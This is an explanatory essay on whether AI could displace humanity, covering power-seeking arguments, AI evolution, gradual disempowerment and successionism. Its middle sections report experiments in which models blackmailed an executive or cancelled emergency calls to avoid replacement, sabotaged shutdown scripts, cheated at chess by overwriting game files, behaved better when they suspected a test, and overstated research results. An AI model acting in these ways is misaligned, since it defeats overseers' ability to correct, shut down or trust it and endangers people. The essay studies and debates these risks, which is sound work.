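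AI research is in between, and the results there have been much less impressive. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI described an attempt to have two models invent a training method as good as a recent one, developed by humans, that the models hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. In an earlier study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. Many forecasts of superintelligence assume that AI will soon speed up its own development, so these failures are a reason to doubt the faster forecasts.

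They are a much weaker reason to think that AI will never get there. In 2016 a panel of AI experts wrote that superhuman robots were probably impossible, and Russell complains that they gave no evidence. That would be hard to write today. It is more useful to ask how soon machines will be better than humans at what Ngo calls the tasks "by which we maintain and exert that control", of which proving theorems is only a small part.

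### LeCun's objection, and why a machine might seek power

Sam Altman once wrote, in a passage quoted by AI Impacts, that two species which both want to be dominant "are going to have conflict". Yann LeCun argues that AI won't want to be dominant. In a Twitter post, he called equating intelligence with dominance the main fallacy in the debate about existential risk. He argues that some people have a drive to dominate because humans evolved in social groups with hierarchies, and that chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have similar drives for the same reason. Orangutans, he says, are very intelligent but lack this drive because they are mostly solitary.

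LeCun adds that the smartest people don't run human societies. Politicians and business leaders often have staff who are cleverer than they are, and most of these staff have no wish to take over. He thinks engineers will design AI to be like these staff, so humans will remain the "apex species", meaning the one that sets the agenda.

He is right that intelligence and ambition are different things, and the staff example shows how much human power depends on money, law and position. But staff members obey for reasons that might not apply to a machine. They need the salary, they can go to prison, and they are only somewhat cleverer than the boss. They also share most of the boss's basic values because they are human. Even so, some dictators started out as trusted subordinates. Anyone who says that engineers *will* design machines to be content with a junior role is assuming that they can, which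 is the main point in dispute.

Orangutans are also an awkward example because their lack of ambition hasn't protected them. The people who cut down their forests wanted timber and land for palm oil, and had no drive to dominate orangutans. So a species can become dominant without seeking to.

Russell makes a more general version of this reply. He argues that a machine with almost any objective will have a reason to protect itself, even if nobody builds in a survival instinct, because "it's hard to achieve objectives if you're dead." A machine built only to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them with more computers, and none if somebody switches it off. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals will find the same intermediate goals useful. This is also why Russell doesn't trust the off switch, which a superintelligent system would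 have thought of too. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, compares the situation to chimpanzees trying to switch off humanity. The chimpanzees might have good reasons to, but people anticipate threats and plan around them.

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalise the idea mathematically. They defined power as the ability to reach valuable states in the future, and showed that in certain simple models, keeping options open serves most possible goals. For example, a machine might be able to shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. A random ranking of the four outcomes will put one of those three first in three cases out of four, so a machine that pursues the top-ranked outcome will usually stay on. If staying on gave it 99 outcomes to choose from, it would stay on in 99 cases out of 100.

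In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) criticizes this reasoning. He accepts that power would help with a wide range of goals. But he points out that money would help with many of his own goals, and he still wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Anyone predicting catastrophe would have to show that AI agents will actually pursue power, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Pursuing some power doesn't imply pursuing that much, since most people want some money and influence but very few want to rule the world.

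Turner's theorem doesn't establish this, because staying switched on falls far short of seizing control of the planet, and engineers don't choose an AI's goals at random. But Thorstad leaves the bank alone because of his other values, and a machine without comparable values wouldn't have his reasons for restraint. His objection is therefore reassuring only to the extent that we can expect to give machines such values.

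At present, an AI system that sought power would still depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and would soon stop working if it got rid of its suppliers. This protection will weaken as companies automate factories and power plants, and a system that could plan ahead might cooperate for as long as it needed us.

### Whether people can give AI suitable goals

Engineers have many examples of training that produced the wrong goal. In one case, they wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but they rewarded the wrong thing, the height of the red brick. The system learned to stand the red brick on its end and then let it fall. In another case, they trained an agent to open chests with keys. It did well in training, but it had learned collecting keys as a goal in itself. In new surroundings with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

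Thorstad doesn't think such cases support fears of a catastrophe, partly because many of them involve very simple systems. A language model that has learned from almost every area of human knowledge is much better at interpreting what people mean. He gave Russell's cancer example to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked whether it would infect everybody with tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was no, because the aim was to save lives and reduce suffering.

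That weakens Russell's example, which depends on a machine that takes its orders absurdly literally. But asking a chatbot what it would do is a poor test of what it will do when it has a job and some power. Rogelberg mentions a 2025 study in which AI systems cheated at chess by overwriting the game's files or getting moves from a chess engine. Those systems were far more sophisticated than the agent with the keys. Understanding isn't enough, either. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a program clever enough to subvert society would have to understand the problems it was causing. Russell replied that it might understand them but still wouldn't treat them as problems unless its objective gave it a reason to.

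### Experiments on self-preservation

In December 2025, Russell gave pre-trial testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes him saying there was evidence that AI systems "are willing to let human beings die" to avoid being switched off. He was probably referring to *Agentic Misalignment*, a study that Anthropic published in June 2025.

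The researchers tested 16 models from several companies. They gave each one a goal and control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the model with a system that had a different goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models noted in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical but attempted it anyway. In a more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the call to the emergency services. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs.

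These rates are weak evidence of how often AI systems blackmail people in ordinary use. The researchers wrote a scenario in which blackmail was almost the only way to avoid replacement, and put the facts needed for it close together in a few emails. They hadn't seen this behaviour in real deployments. When they removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the models didn't blackmail anyone.

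A model might also have treated the scenario as fiction and continued the story in the obvious way. The researchers checked this by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in about 7% of those where it concluded it was a test. If it were only continuing a story, one would expect more blackmail in the runs it took to be tests. The result also makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring, since a model may behave well partly because it has recognised the test.

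In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next one. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When told to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the program in 7 of 100. Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, then investigated and found that the sabotage stopped once the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over finishing the task.

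The DeepMind result suggests that the models were confused about which order to follow and were not particularly attached to staying on. That is reassuring about those models, since one clear sentence fixed the problem. But it does little to weaken Russell's argument, which doesn't depend on a survival instinct. He predicted that machines would resist being switched off because it would stop them from finishing their work. Disabling an off switch to get through some maths problems is a small example of this.

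### Hinton's "maternal instincts"

In August 2025, Hinton proposed that if machines are going to be smarter than people and hard to keep subordinate, developers should give them something like maternal instincts so that they care about us. He said the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent party controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* adds that he sees room for international cooperation here, because every country wants AI to support people rather than replace them.

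Hinton also expects the maternal instinct to last. He argues that most of these AI mothers wouldn't want to get rid of it because they wouldn't want us to die. This is an application of instrumental convergence, since a machine that cares about people has a reason to protect that concern from tampering. But a machine that cares about people in a slightly wrong way has the same reason to resist correction.

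The most obvious objection to giving AI maternal instincts is that nobody knows how to do it. Evolution took millions of years to produce maternal care, which works through hormones and bodies that machines don't have. The proposal restates the alignment problem without explaining how to solve it.

LeCun was more sympathetic. He called the proposal a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI", in which engineers wire in guardrails so that a system can only act to achieve the goals they give it. His guardrails include subservience to humans and empathy, plus many simple rules such as "Don't run people over". He noted that human parental instincts extend to other species, so people often look after helpless animals, including ones they might otherwise eat. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since people do eat many such animals. Russell's objection to fixed objectives also applies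 to a long list of rules, because somebody has to think of everything in advance.

The two proposals would leave people in different positions. LeCun's AI would obey, so humans would still set the agenda. Hinton's AI would look after us, and a baby doesn't really control its mother. It can get her out of bed at three in the morning, but she decides where they live and what it eats. By the definition used here, the mother is the dominant species. Hinton's plan is therefore better understood as a way to survive losing control than as a way to keep it. (Whether losing control to a kind successor would be bad is a separate question.)

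### Whether good behaviour carries over to new situations

Any such plan depends on training that still works in situations the engineers didn't foresee. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why*, which reports some encouraging results from experiments with older Claude models. When they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents explaining how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits.

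A good score can therefore mean that a model has learned little beyond the test, while teaching it the reasons seems to carry over to more situations. That supports Thorstad's view that a system with a good understanding of morality is less likely to go badly wrong. But in December 2026 another Anthropic team, which studies how models work internally, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A superintelligent system would face situations far stranger than any of these tests. Monitoring could catch some of what training misses, but researchers are finding the most capable models increasingly hard to monitor.

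### How likely it is that humans would lose control

Hinton puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%. When Russell was asked during his testimony whether there was any scientifically reliable way to arrive at such a percentage, he said it was very difficult, partly because nobody understands how these systems work. He also said he didn't know where other people's widely quoted figures came from.

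According to PC Gamer, Russell wants the risk from AI to be comparable to the background risk from events like asteroid strikes, or lower, and thinks people would accept something close to 1 in 100 million per year. Spread evenly over 30 years, Hinton's estimate comes to between 0.35% and 0.74% a year, which is at least 350,000 times higher. Even if Hinton has overestimated the danger a thousandfold, it would still be hundreds of times too high for Russell. An accelerationist would object that this standard ignores what people would lose by waiting.

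## Whether natural selection would favour AI over people

Russell expects machines to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Another argument is that competition will favour the systems that are best at spreading, whatever goals developers give them. If so, a laboratory that solved alignment for its own models could still lose its market to less careful designs. The idea is nearly as old as the theory of evolution. Boudry and Friederich quote the novelist Samuel Butler in *The Selfish Machine?*. He predicted in 1863 that people would become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man".

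### Whether AI is a species

The best-known definition of a species, from the biologist Ernst Mayr, is a group of populations whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders. AI systems don't meet this definition because they don't breed. Bacteria don't meet it either, since they reproduce by dividing in two, but biologists still sort them into species. Other definitions treat a species as a separate branch of the family tree. These suit AI a little better, because developers often copy a model's weights (the numbers a network learns in training) and then train each copy for a different job.

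However, separate lines of AI models keep mixing. Developers train new models on the output of old ones, merge the weights of two models, and borrow rivals' techniques, so a model can pick up a habit from another company's system. It's also hard to say what counts as one individual, since a single set of weights may be holding a million conversations at once. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes how people and AI could become a single evolutionary unit. Children would inherit copies of their parents' AI along with their genes, and selection would act on the combination.

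None of this defeats the dominant species argument, because it is about control rather than ancestry. Natural selection doesn't require species either. But calling AIs a species suggests that they would unite against us, although members of a real species often don't side with each other. Male lions, for example, kill cubs fathered by other males. It also suggests that AIs would have an evolved animal's drives to survive, multiply and fend off rivals, which requires a separate argument.

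### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection may become the main influence on what AI systems are like. Because natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, he concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

"Selfish" here means behaving in ways that help a system spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. The lancet liver fluke, which means no harm, takes over an ant and makes it climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat the ant and become the fluke's next host.

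Hendrycks takes the conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

- Variation: individuals differ from one another.
- Inheritance, which Hendrycks calls retention: later versions resemble earlier ones.
- Differential success: some variants spread faster than others.

AI systems vary because many companies build them and customers adapt them to different jobs. They also inherit traits from earlier systems, since copies of weights are nearly perfect and even a model trained from scratch reuses old data and designs. Developers can sometimes train a particular trait away, though. Some models also spread much faster than others because people choose them.

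So AI meets all three of Lewontin's conditions, but so do web browsers, one of Hendrycks's own examples. Microsoft stopped people from removing Internet Explorer, and being hard to remove is the trait that Hendrycks fears in AI. Internet Explorer still lost to Chrome, because people wanted a faster and safer browser. The conditions guarantee that some traits will spread, but not that those traits will be selfish.

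Hendrycks argues that natural selection would favour AI over people by imagining companies that give their AI agents broad goals and a few rules. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it usually does better, and rivals copy it. Agents that are harder to switch off last longer. After months without trouble, managers stop checking. Eventually AIs design their own successors, producing many generations a day, and the original designers' intentions stop mattering.

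Animals sometimes evolve to help others, mainly their relatives and those likely to return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that this would protect people from machines that greatly surpass them. AIs might keep humans around at first because varied groups make better decisions, but he points out that adding far less capable members, such as toddlers on a jury, does not improve a group's decisions.

The lawbreaking agent outcompetes the honest one only while it escapes punishment. If courts fined companies heavily for what their agents did, the honest agent could easily earn more. The speed of AI generations also matters less, at least while customers choose the agents, because even if a system can rewrite itself a thousand times in an hour, a company may need months to find out whether its new agent is any good.

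### The arithmetic of selection

In 1970, George Price published an equation for how the average of any trait changes in a population. It contains nothing specific to genes, so it works for software. The part that describes selection is:

change in average trait = Cov(fitness, trait) / average fitness

Fitness is the number of copies each system leaves in the next round. Covariance (Cov) is positive if systems with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and negative if they tend to leave fewer.

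Suppose that 10% of deployed systems seek autonomy, meaning that they try to reduce people's control over them, and that their numbers multiply by 1.2 each round while the number of other systems stays the same. The trait equals 1 for systems that seek autonomy and 0 for the others. The covariance between the trait and fitness is then 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018, and average fitness is 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.02. Dividing the covariance by average fitness gives a rise of about 1.8 percentage points in one round, from 10% to 11.8%.

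That compounds, even though it looks harmless. It also compounds in the other direction if developers and buyers reward deference, so that the number of deferential systems grows by a factor of 1.2 while the number of others stays the same.

| Rounds | Share seeking autonomy, if autonomy spreads faster | Share seeking autonomy, if deference spreads faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 12 | 50% | 1.2% |
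| 24 | 90% | 0.1% |

Price's full equation has a second term for changes between a system and its successors, including those made by retraining. If developers found one in six of the autonomy-seeking systems each round and retrained them to defer, they would cancel the whole advantage, because 1.2 × 5/6 = 1. This is a modest requirement if the safety team can tell which systems to retrain. If its tests reliably miss one kind of autonomy-seeking system, that kind will keep multiplying.

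### Breeding dogs, and breeding AI

Boudry and Friederich argue that AI's evolution so far has been domestication. Domestic animals also compete to reproduce, but a breeder decides which ones succeed and can choose the docile ones. Engineers have even more control than breeders, because they make changes with some idea of the effects and can throw out a whole design and start again. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that people select AI for usefulness, which tends to make it submissive, even sycophantic.

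Hendrycks expected sycophancy too, but he takes it as a warning. People reward answers that they *think* are right, so a system can do well by only appearing useful. A sycophantic system is unlikely to seize power, but it shows that breeding AI for the behaviour people reward can produce traits nobody intended.

Competition also limits what AI developers can choose. A dog breeder can keep breeding gentle dogs whatever the neighbours do, but a company whose agents ask permission at every step may lose customers to one whose agents act without asking. Hendrycks thinks developers have already traded a lot of safety for performance. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could read, but the systems that overtook it learned for themselves, and nobody fully understands how they work.

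In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that the market rewards good behaviour as well, and that companies retrain models that misbehave. He's right about misbehaviour that customers notice and dislike, such as an agent deleting their files. But the market helps much less when the customer wants an agent that acts without asking, or when the harm falls on someone else.

In a 2026 dispute, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Evolvable AI* distinguished "breeder" scenarios, where people control which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection happens without them. They argued that the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring, because breeding cows for milk didn't make them harder to control, but breeding AI for intelligence could. Boudry replied that chess programs have become vastly better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a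 chess program can only choose moves on a board, so it is a poor guide to agents with access to email and bank accounts.

Boudry's opponents also point out that anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and that some users will select models for being addictive or for getting past filters. Boudry compares this to the thousands of farmers and dog owners who bred animals without a central plan. AI is less likely to evolve in one direction when many breeders have different tastes, and if criminals breed a harmful AI, the fault lies with the criminals. This counts against the claim that all AI will turn selfish, but it is less reassuring about any particular AI, since people have also bred dogs to fight.

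In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that even careful breeding can fail. Breeders judge a complex system by its behaviour in tests, so they can easily miss a very rare, catastrophic failure. This reliance on tests is probably the weakest point in the domestication argument, since an AI model, unlike a dog, may recognise when it is being tested.

### What happens if AI goes feral

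Both sides agree that AI reproducing without human supervision would be dangerous. In an experiment called Tierra, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved, and then parasites of those parasites, although nobody had designed any.

The disagreement is about how close today's AI is to this. Müller and his co-authors think some new methods are slowly moving towards it, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code. Boudry objects that which agents produce offspring depends mainly on their scores on coding tests that people chose, so this is still breeding. In reply, Müller and his co-authors cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited security flaws to do it. They accept that these abilities didn't come from evolution. But feral AI would need to be able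 to reproduce, among other things, and some systems now seem capable of it.

Feral AI could be very hard to eradicate, since every imperfect attempt would spare the systems best at evading it, as antibiotics spare resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this but expects a long contest like the one with computer viruses, which have never brought down civilisation. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, or predators their prey. In a footnote he admits that our ancestors were an exception, since they drove several species of large animals to extinction. This exception is awkward for his argument because those animals faced a far more intelligent rival, as people might with AI.

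Boudry answers that feral AIs would also have to beat the tame ones working for us. That could well be enough to stop them, if the tame systems are at least as capable and stay tame. Feral AIs might also keep some of the traits we gave them. One of Boudry's readers points out that feral dogs still wag their tails, because they keep much of what people bred into them.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

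Even if the breeders succeed and every AI does what its owner asks, selection would still act on the companies and governments that use AI. A company that replaces expensive staff with cheap AI can undercut one that doesn't, and a government that relies on AI may outdo one that waits for people to decide. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call the result "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose their jobs and with them their economic importance. Governments that no longer depend on people's work have less reason to listen to them. AI also produces more and more of the culture that shapes what people want, including how much power they want to give AI.

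The change could begin well before AI replaces anybody. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a stage in which people with AI assistants compete against people without them. If the assisted work sells better but reflects its makers' values less, the economy will drift away from those values.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, explained the political part to the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025. He thinks states have treated their citizens well for the past two or three centuries because they needed them as workers and soldiers. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He expects people to live in luxury for a while after they stop being needed, but he fears what happens once the machine economy has grown so much that land or energy becomes scarce. A family's acre of land could then look like a selfish waste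 of resources that might run millions of digital minds.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, contains the best objection to this. If AI does all the work, the profits go to the people who own the AI. They can have AI invest the money, and governments can tax it for everyone else's benefit. This would concentrate power in very few hands, but humans would still hold it. The notes question why the few dozen people in charge of the leading countries and companies would let themselves lose power when they could ask a truthful superintelligent adviser what was about to happen. They rate the loss of power by *all* humans, if alignment is solved, as about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

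Duvenaud answers that owning everything hasn't always been enough. The English aristocracy held the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but largely missed out on the new wealth. Kings once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads. But Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him, and James II fled the country, so the history of the English monarchy is better evidence that rulers lose power when somebody takes it from them than that they lose it without noticing. Duvenaud calls whether people would keep their property "one of the fuzzier parts" of the story, yet he puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%.

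The objection is also less comforting than it sounds. If a few dozen people controlled all the AI and everyone else lived on what those few chose to give them, humans would still be the dominant species, but most people would have no more say than if AI were dominant.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe changes that reinforce one another and hardly any resistance to them. Duvenaud does expect people to resist, but he thinks they would lose. If 30% or 40% of the population had no work and plenty of time to block roads, he says, governments would restrict protest in order to survive. A strike is a weak threat from people whose work nobody needs, but many would start resisting earlier, when they saw their jobs going and still had votes, savings and employers who depended on them. They would also have more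 time to stop the process than they would in a sudden takeover, because it is slow.

### Whether AI would gain more from trade than from conquest

Even AIs with goals very different from ours might prefer to trade with us. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that current law pushes humans and AIs towards war, and that giving AIs some legal rights could prevent it.

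Suppose that people and AIs each choose between peace and attack, and that invented numbers show how much each outcome is worth to them. Each side gets 3 if both choose peace and 1 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1, although both would have preferred peace.

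Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, as companies do. *Beyond Control*, an essay on the same proposal, gives the example of an AI that trades a cancer cure for computing power to use on its own goals. If a long series of such deals raised the value of peace to 6, attacking a peaceful partner would leave the attacker 2 worse off. But a side that expected an attack would still do better to fight back or strike first, because it would get 1 instead of 0. Trade therefore gives each side a reason to keep the peace only if it believes the other will too.

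The numbers also hold only if an attacker would lose a lot by attacking. A much more powerful AI might win easily and take everything people own. If that were worth 10 to the AI and trade were worth only 6, it would still gain more by attacking than by trading.

Unequal partners do sometimes cooperate in nature. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among them, apparently because the wolves prefer to hunt rodents and keep other predators away. People protect bees because bees pollinate crops. People pay little attention to most species, such as plankton, but indifference didn't protect orangutans, whose forests people wanted. Boudry and Friederich note that people and their livestock now make up more than 96% of the total weight of mammals.

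The trade argument also requires people to have something to sell. Economists point out that trade can benefit both partners even if one is better at everything, because the weaker partner can specialise in whatever it does least badly. This doesn't guarantee that the weaker partner will earn enough to live on. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960. Their numbers fell because tractors and trucks did their work more cheaply and feeding them was no longer worth the money, not because anyone attacked them. Unlike horses, people can own property and could live on rent, but only while somebody enforces their rights.

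Property rights for AIs could weaken the main reassurance about gradual disempowerment, which was that AI's earnings would belong to people. If AIs could own what they earned, they would have less reason to attack us, but they could gradually buy up the land and energy we need.

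## Whether it would be bad for AI to replace humanity

Humanity could lose its place to AI without being attacked, and successionists would accept or even welcome that. They often conflate three claims: that AI will replace humans, that resisting is futile, and that the replacement would be good. Neither of the first two implies the third. The Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, and perhaps nobody can prevent it, but hardly anyone looks forward to it. The first claim doesn't imply the second either, since AI might replace humans only because people decided not to resist.

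### Sutton's argument for succession

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), is fairly careful to keep the prediction apart from the approval. In September 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel four reasons to expect succession:

- Humanity has no government or shared view that could settle how the world should be run.
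- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They won't stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
- Over time, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will inevitably pass to AI or to humans augmented by AI, whereas the conclusion of the dominant species argument is only that AI may become dominant. The lack of a world government doesn't show that countries can't prevent the transfer of power. Countries that agreed on little else still phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Stopping superintelligence may be much harder, but that needs its own argument. Sutton also counts augmented humans as successors, and many people who dread being replaced by machines would mind such successors much less.

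Sutton welcomes succession partly because people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and he thinks building a mind would be a great success. He also places it in a cosmic sequence in which dust became stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed beings. Parents can make intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works, but he expects people to understand the machines they design. In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, he recommends embracing the move to designed beings with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

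We can learn from the history what order the stages came in, but not whether each one was an improvement. Engineers still can't fully explain the networks they train, so in that respect today's AI is more like children than like designed beings.

Sutton grants that some kinds of succession would be bad. When he suggested that we could choose to see AIs as our offspring, Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and that kinship wouldn't make anyone comfortable giving them power. Patel wanted to give AIs values such as honesty, as parents try to do with children. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to give them, but he agreed that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". That condition is hard to meet, because most people haven't agreed to be succeeded by AI. Sutton has also been less cautious. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay by Hendrycks in AI Frontiers,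 reports that when asked about AI causing human extinction, he said it would be OK if people really "were holding the universe back".

### Larry Page, Elon Musk and the charge of speciesism

The most famous argument about succession took place between Musk and Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, at Musk's 44th birthday party in Napa Valley in July 2015. According to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said that the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future.

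Musk told a harsher version in April 2026 while testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived (Dawn, *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*). *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk traced OpenAI's existence to the insult.

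Page's side of the conversation comes entirely from other people. Metz and colleagues interviewed two guests from the party, so the insult is fairly well supported. The remark about extinction comes from Musk, who was trying to convince a jury that he had founded OpenAI to protect humanity. He also did not mention the merging in his testimony. The date is uncertain too, since Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* reports that Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places the quarrel at Musk's 2013 party.

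Speciesism means giving a being's interests more or less weight because of its species alone. The usual argument against it compares it to racism, and that argument is easy to extend to machines. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) proposes that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton similarly argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves.

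Someone can accept all of this and still object to human extinction. A machine that killed a person to take her place would wrong her because she wanted to live, and it would wrong a chimpanzee or another machine for the same reason. The charge of speciesism applies to people who would let a conscious machine suffer because it is a machine, but not to Musk's stated fear that everybody would die.

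### Valuing intelligence and valuing wellbeing

Successionists disagree about what would make the successors worth having. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, called future robots our "mind children" in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He expected them to displace us, though he also imagined surgeons moving a person's mind into a machine piece by piece, so that some people could join them. Parents usually hope their children will outlive them and do better, which makes the comparison attractive, but children can normally do well while their parents are still alive, and they don't replace other people's children.

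Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind the Beff Jezos persona, cares about intelligence. AI Frontiers quotes him as writing that anyone who wants more of it in the universe shouldn't stay "perpetually anchored to the human form". He wants people to follow the "will of the universe", by which he means a physical tendency towards civilisations that capture more energy and use it on a larger scale. But the universe has no wishes that we would frustrate by ignoring this tendency. A reader replying to *Unpicking Extinction*, an online survey of views on the subject, thinks Verdon treats entropy as a follower of Ayn Rand treats money, as a sign of being on the right track and not as good in itself. If so, Verdon still has to explain what goal entropy shows progress towards.

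Daniel Faggella interviews AI researchers about what should come after humanity and asks them how to create a "worthy successor". He put the question to Sutton in *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. Some successors would presumably be unworthy, so anyone who uses the term needs a standard for telling worthy successors from unworthy ones.

Many philosophers judge whether replacement would be bad by its effect on wellbeing. Hendrycks's essay distinguishes successionists who want to maximise intelligence, complexity and energy use from those who want to maximise happiness. He calls the first group "accelerationists", which is too broad, because most accelerationists don't want to be replaced. The distinction is still useful, because a machine could be very intelligent without feeling anything, or very happy with little intelligence.

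### The total utilitarian route to replacement

Total utilitarianism is the moral theory that the best outcome has the greatest sum of wellbeing, whoever has it. It leads to replacement if one adds some claims about AI:

1. Some AIs will be sentient, meaning that they can feel pleasure and pain.
2. The same amount of wellbeing counts equally in any species.
3. AIs could get far more wellbeing than people out of the same resources.
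4. Resources are limited, so whatever people use is unavailable to AIs.
5. The best outcome is the one with the most wellbeing in total.
6. So it would be best to give AIs everything, even if people died out.

Nobody knows whether the first premise is true. The second is the rejection of speciesism. Shulman and Bostrom focus mostly on the third, and list nine ways in which digital minds might outdo us. They could reproduce as fast as someone can buy computers. They could need less energy to stay alive. If the energy that sustains one person for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would yield 120 times as much life. They could also think thousands of times faster, fitting thousands of years of experience into one year.

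AIs might also enjoy themselves more. Pain and pleasure evolved to steer animals' behaviour, and a few seconds in a fire can stop an animal from ever having more offspring, while no single meal improves its chances of reproducing by nearly as much. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution therefore made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. Engineers wouldn't have to copy that imbalance, or the boredom that dulls our pleasures. This part is speculative, but the argument needs only one or two of the nine to work.

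The philosopher Robert Nozick anticipated the problem in 1974, when he imagined a "utility monster" that gains more from every sacrifice than its victims lose. Utilitarianism seems to require that "we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw", and Nozick took this as a reason to reject the theory. Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing a "super-beneficiary", because they think "utility monster" might insult beings that could really exist.

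*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* points out that the definition describes an individual, but fast reproduction makes digital minds outweigh us as a group, even if each one is no happier than a person. The conclusion looks less strange when it is about a group. Sacrificing everyone to one ecstatic being seems monstrous, but most people already think that a thousand hungry strangers have a stronger claim to food than one.

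Large numbers of digital minds would also create problems for people who aren't utilitarians. If a government pays everyone an equal basic income, including digital minds, and they multiply quickly, the payment will soon fall below what a human needs to survive. If they can vote, they can outvote us on taxes and property. Avoiding this would mean either giving humans special treatment or restricting how fast digital minds reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom find the second option easier to defend, because we would probably restrict human reproduction too if people could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste.

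### A 99.99% share for digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom write that once super-beneficiaries exist, a simple utilitarian would give them everything and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful". They don't recommend this. They compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving all resources to super-beneficiaries, or giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For a total utilitarian, the third policy is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest that for humans it may be more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because advanced technology would make total resources so much larger.

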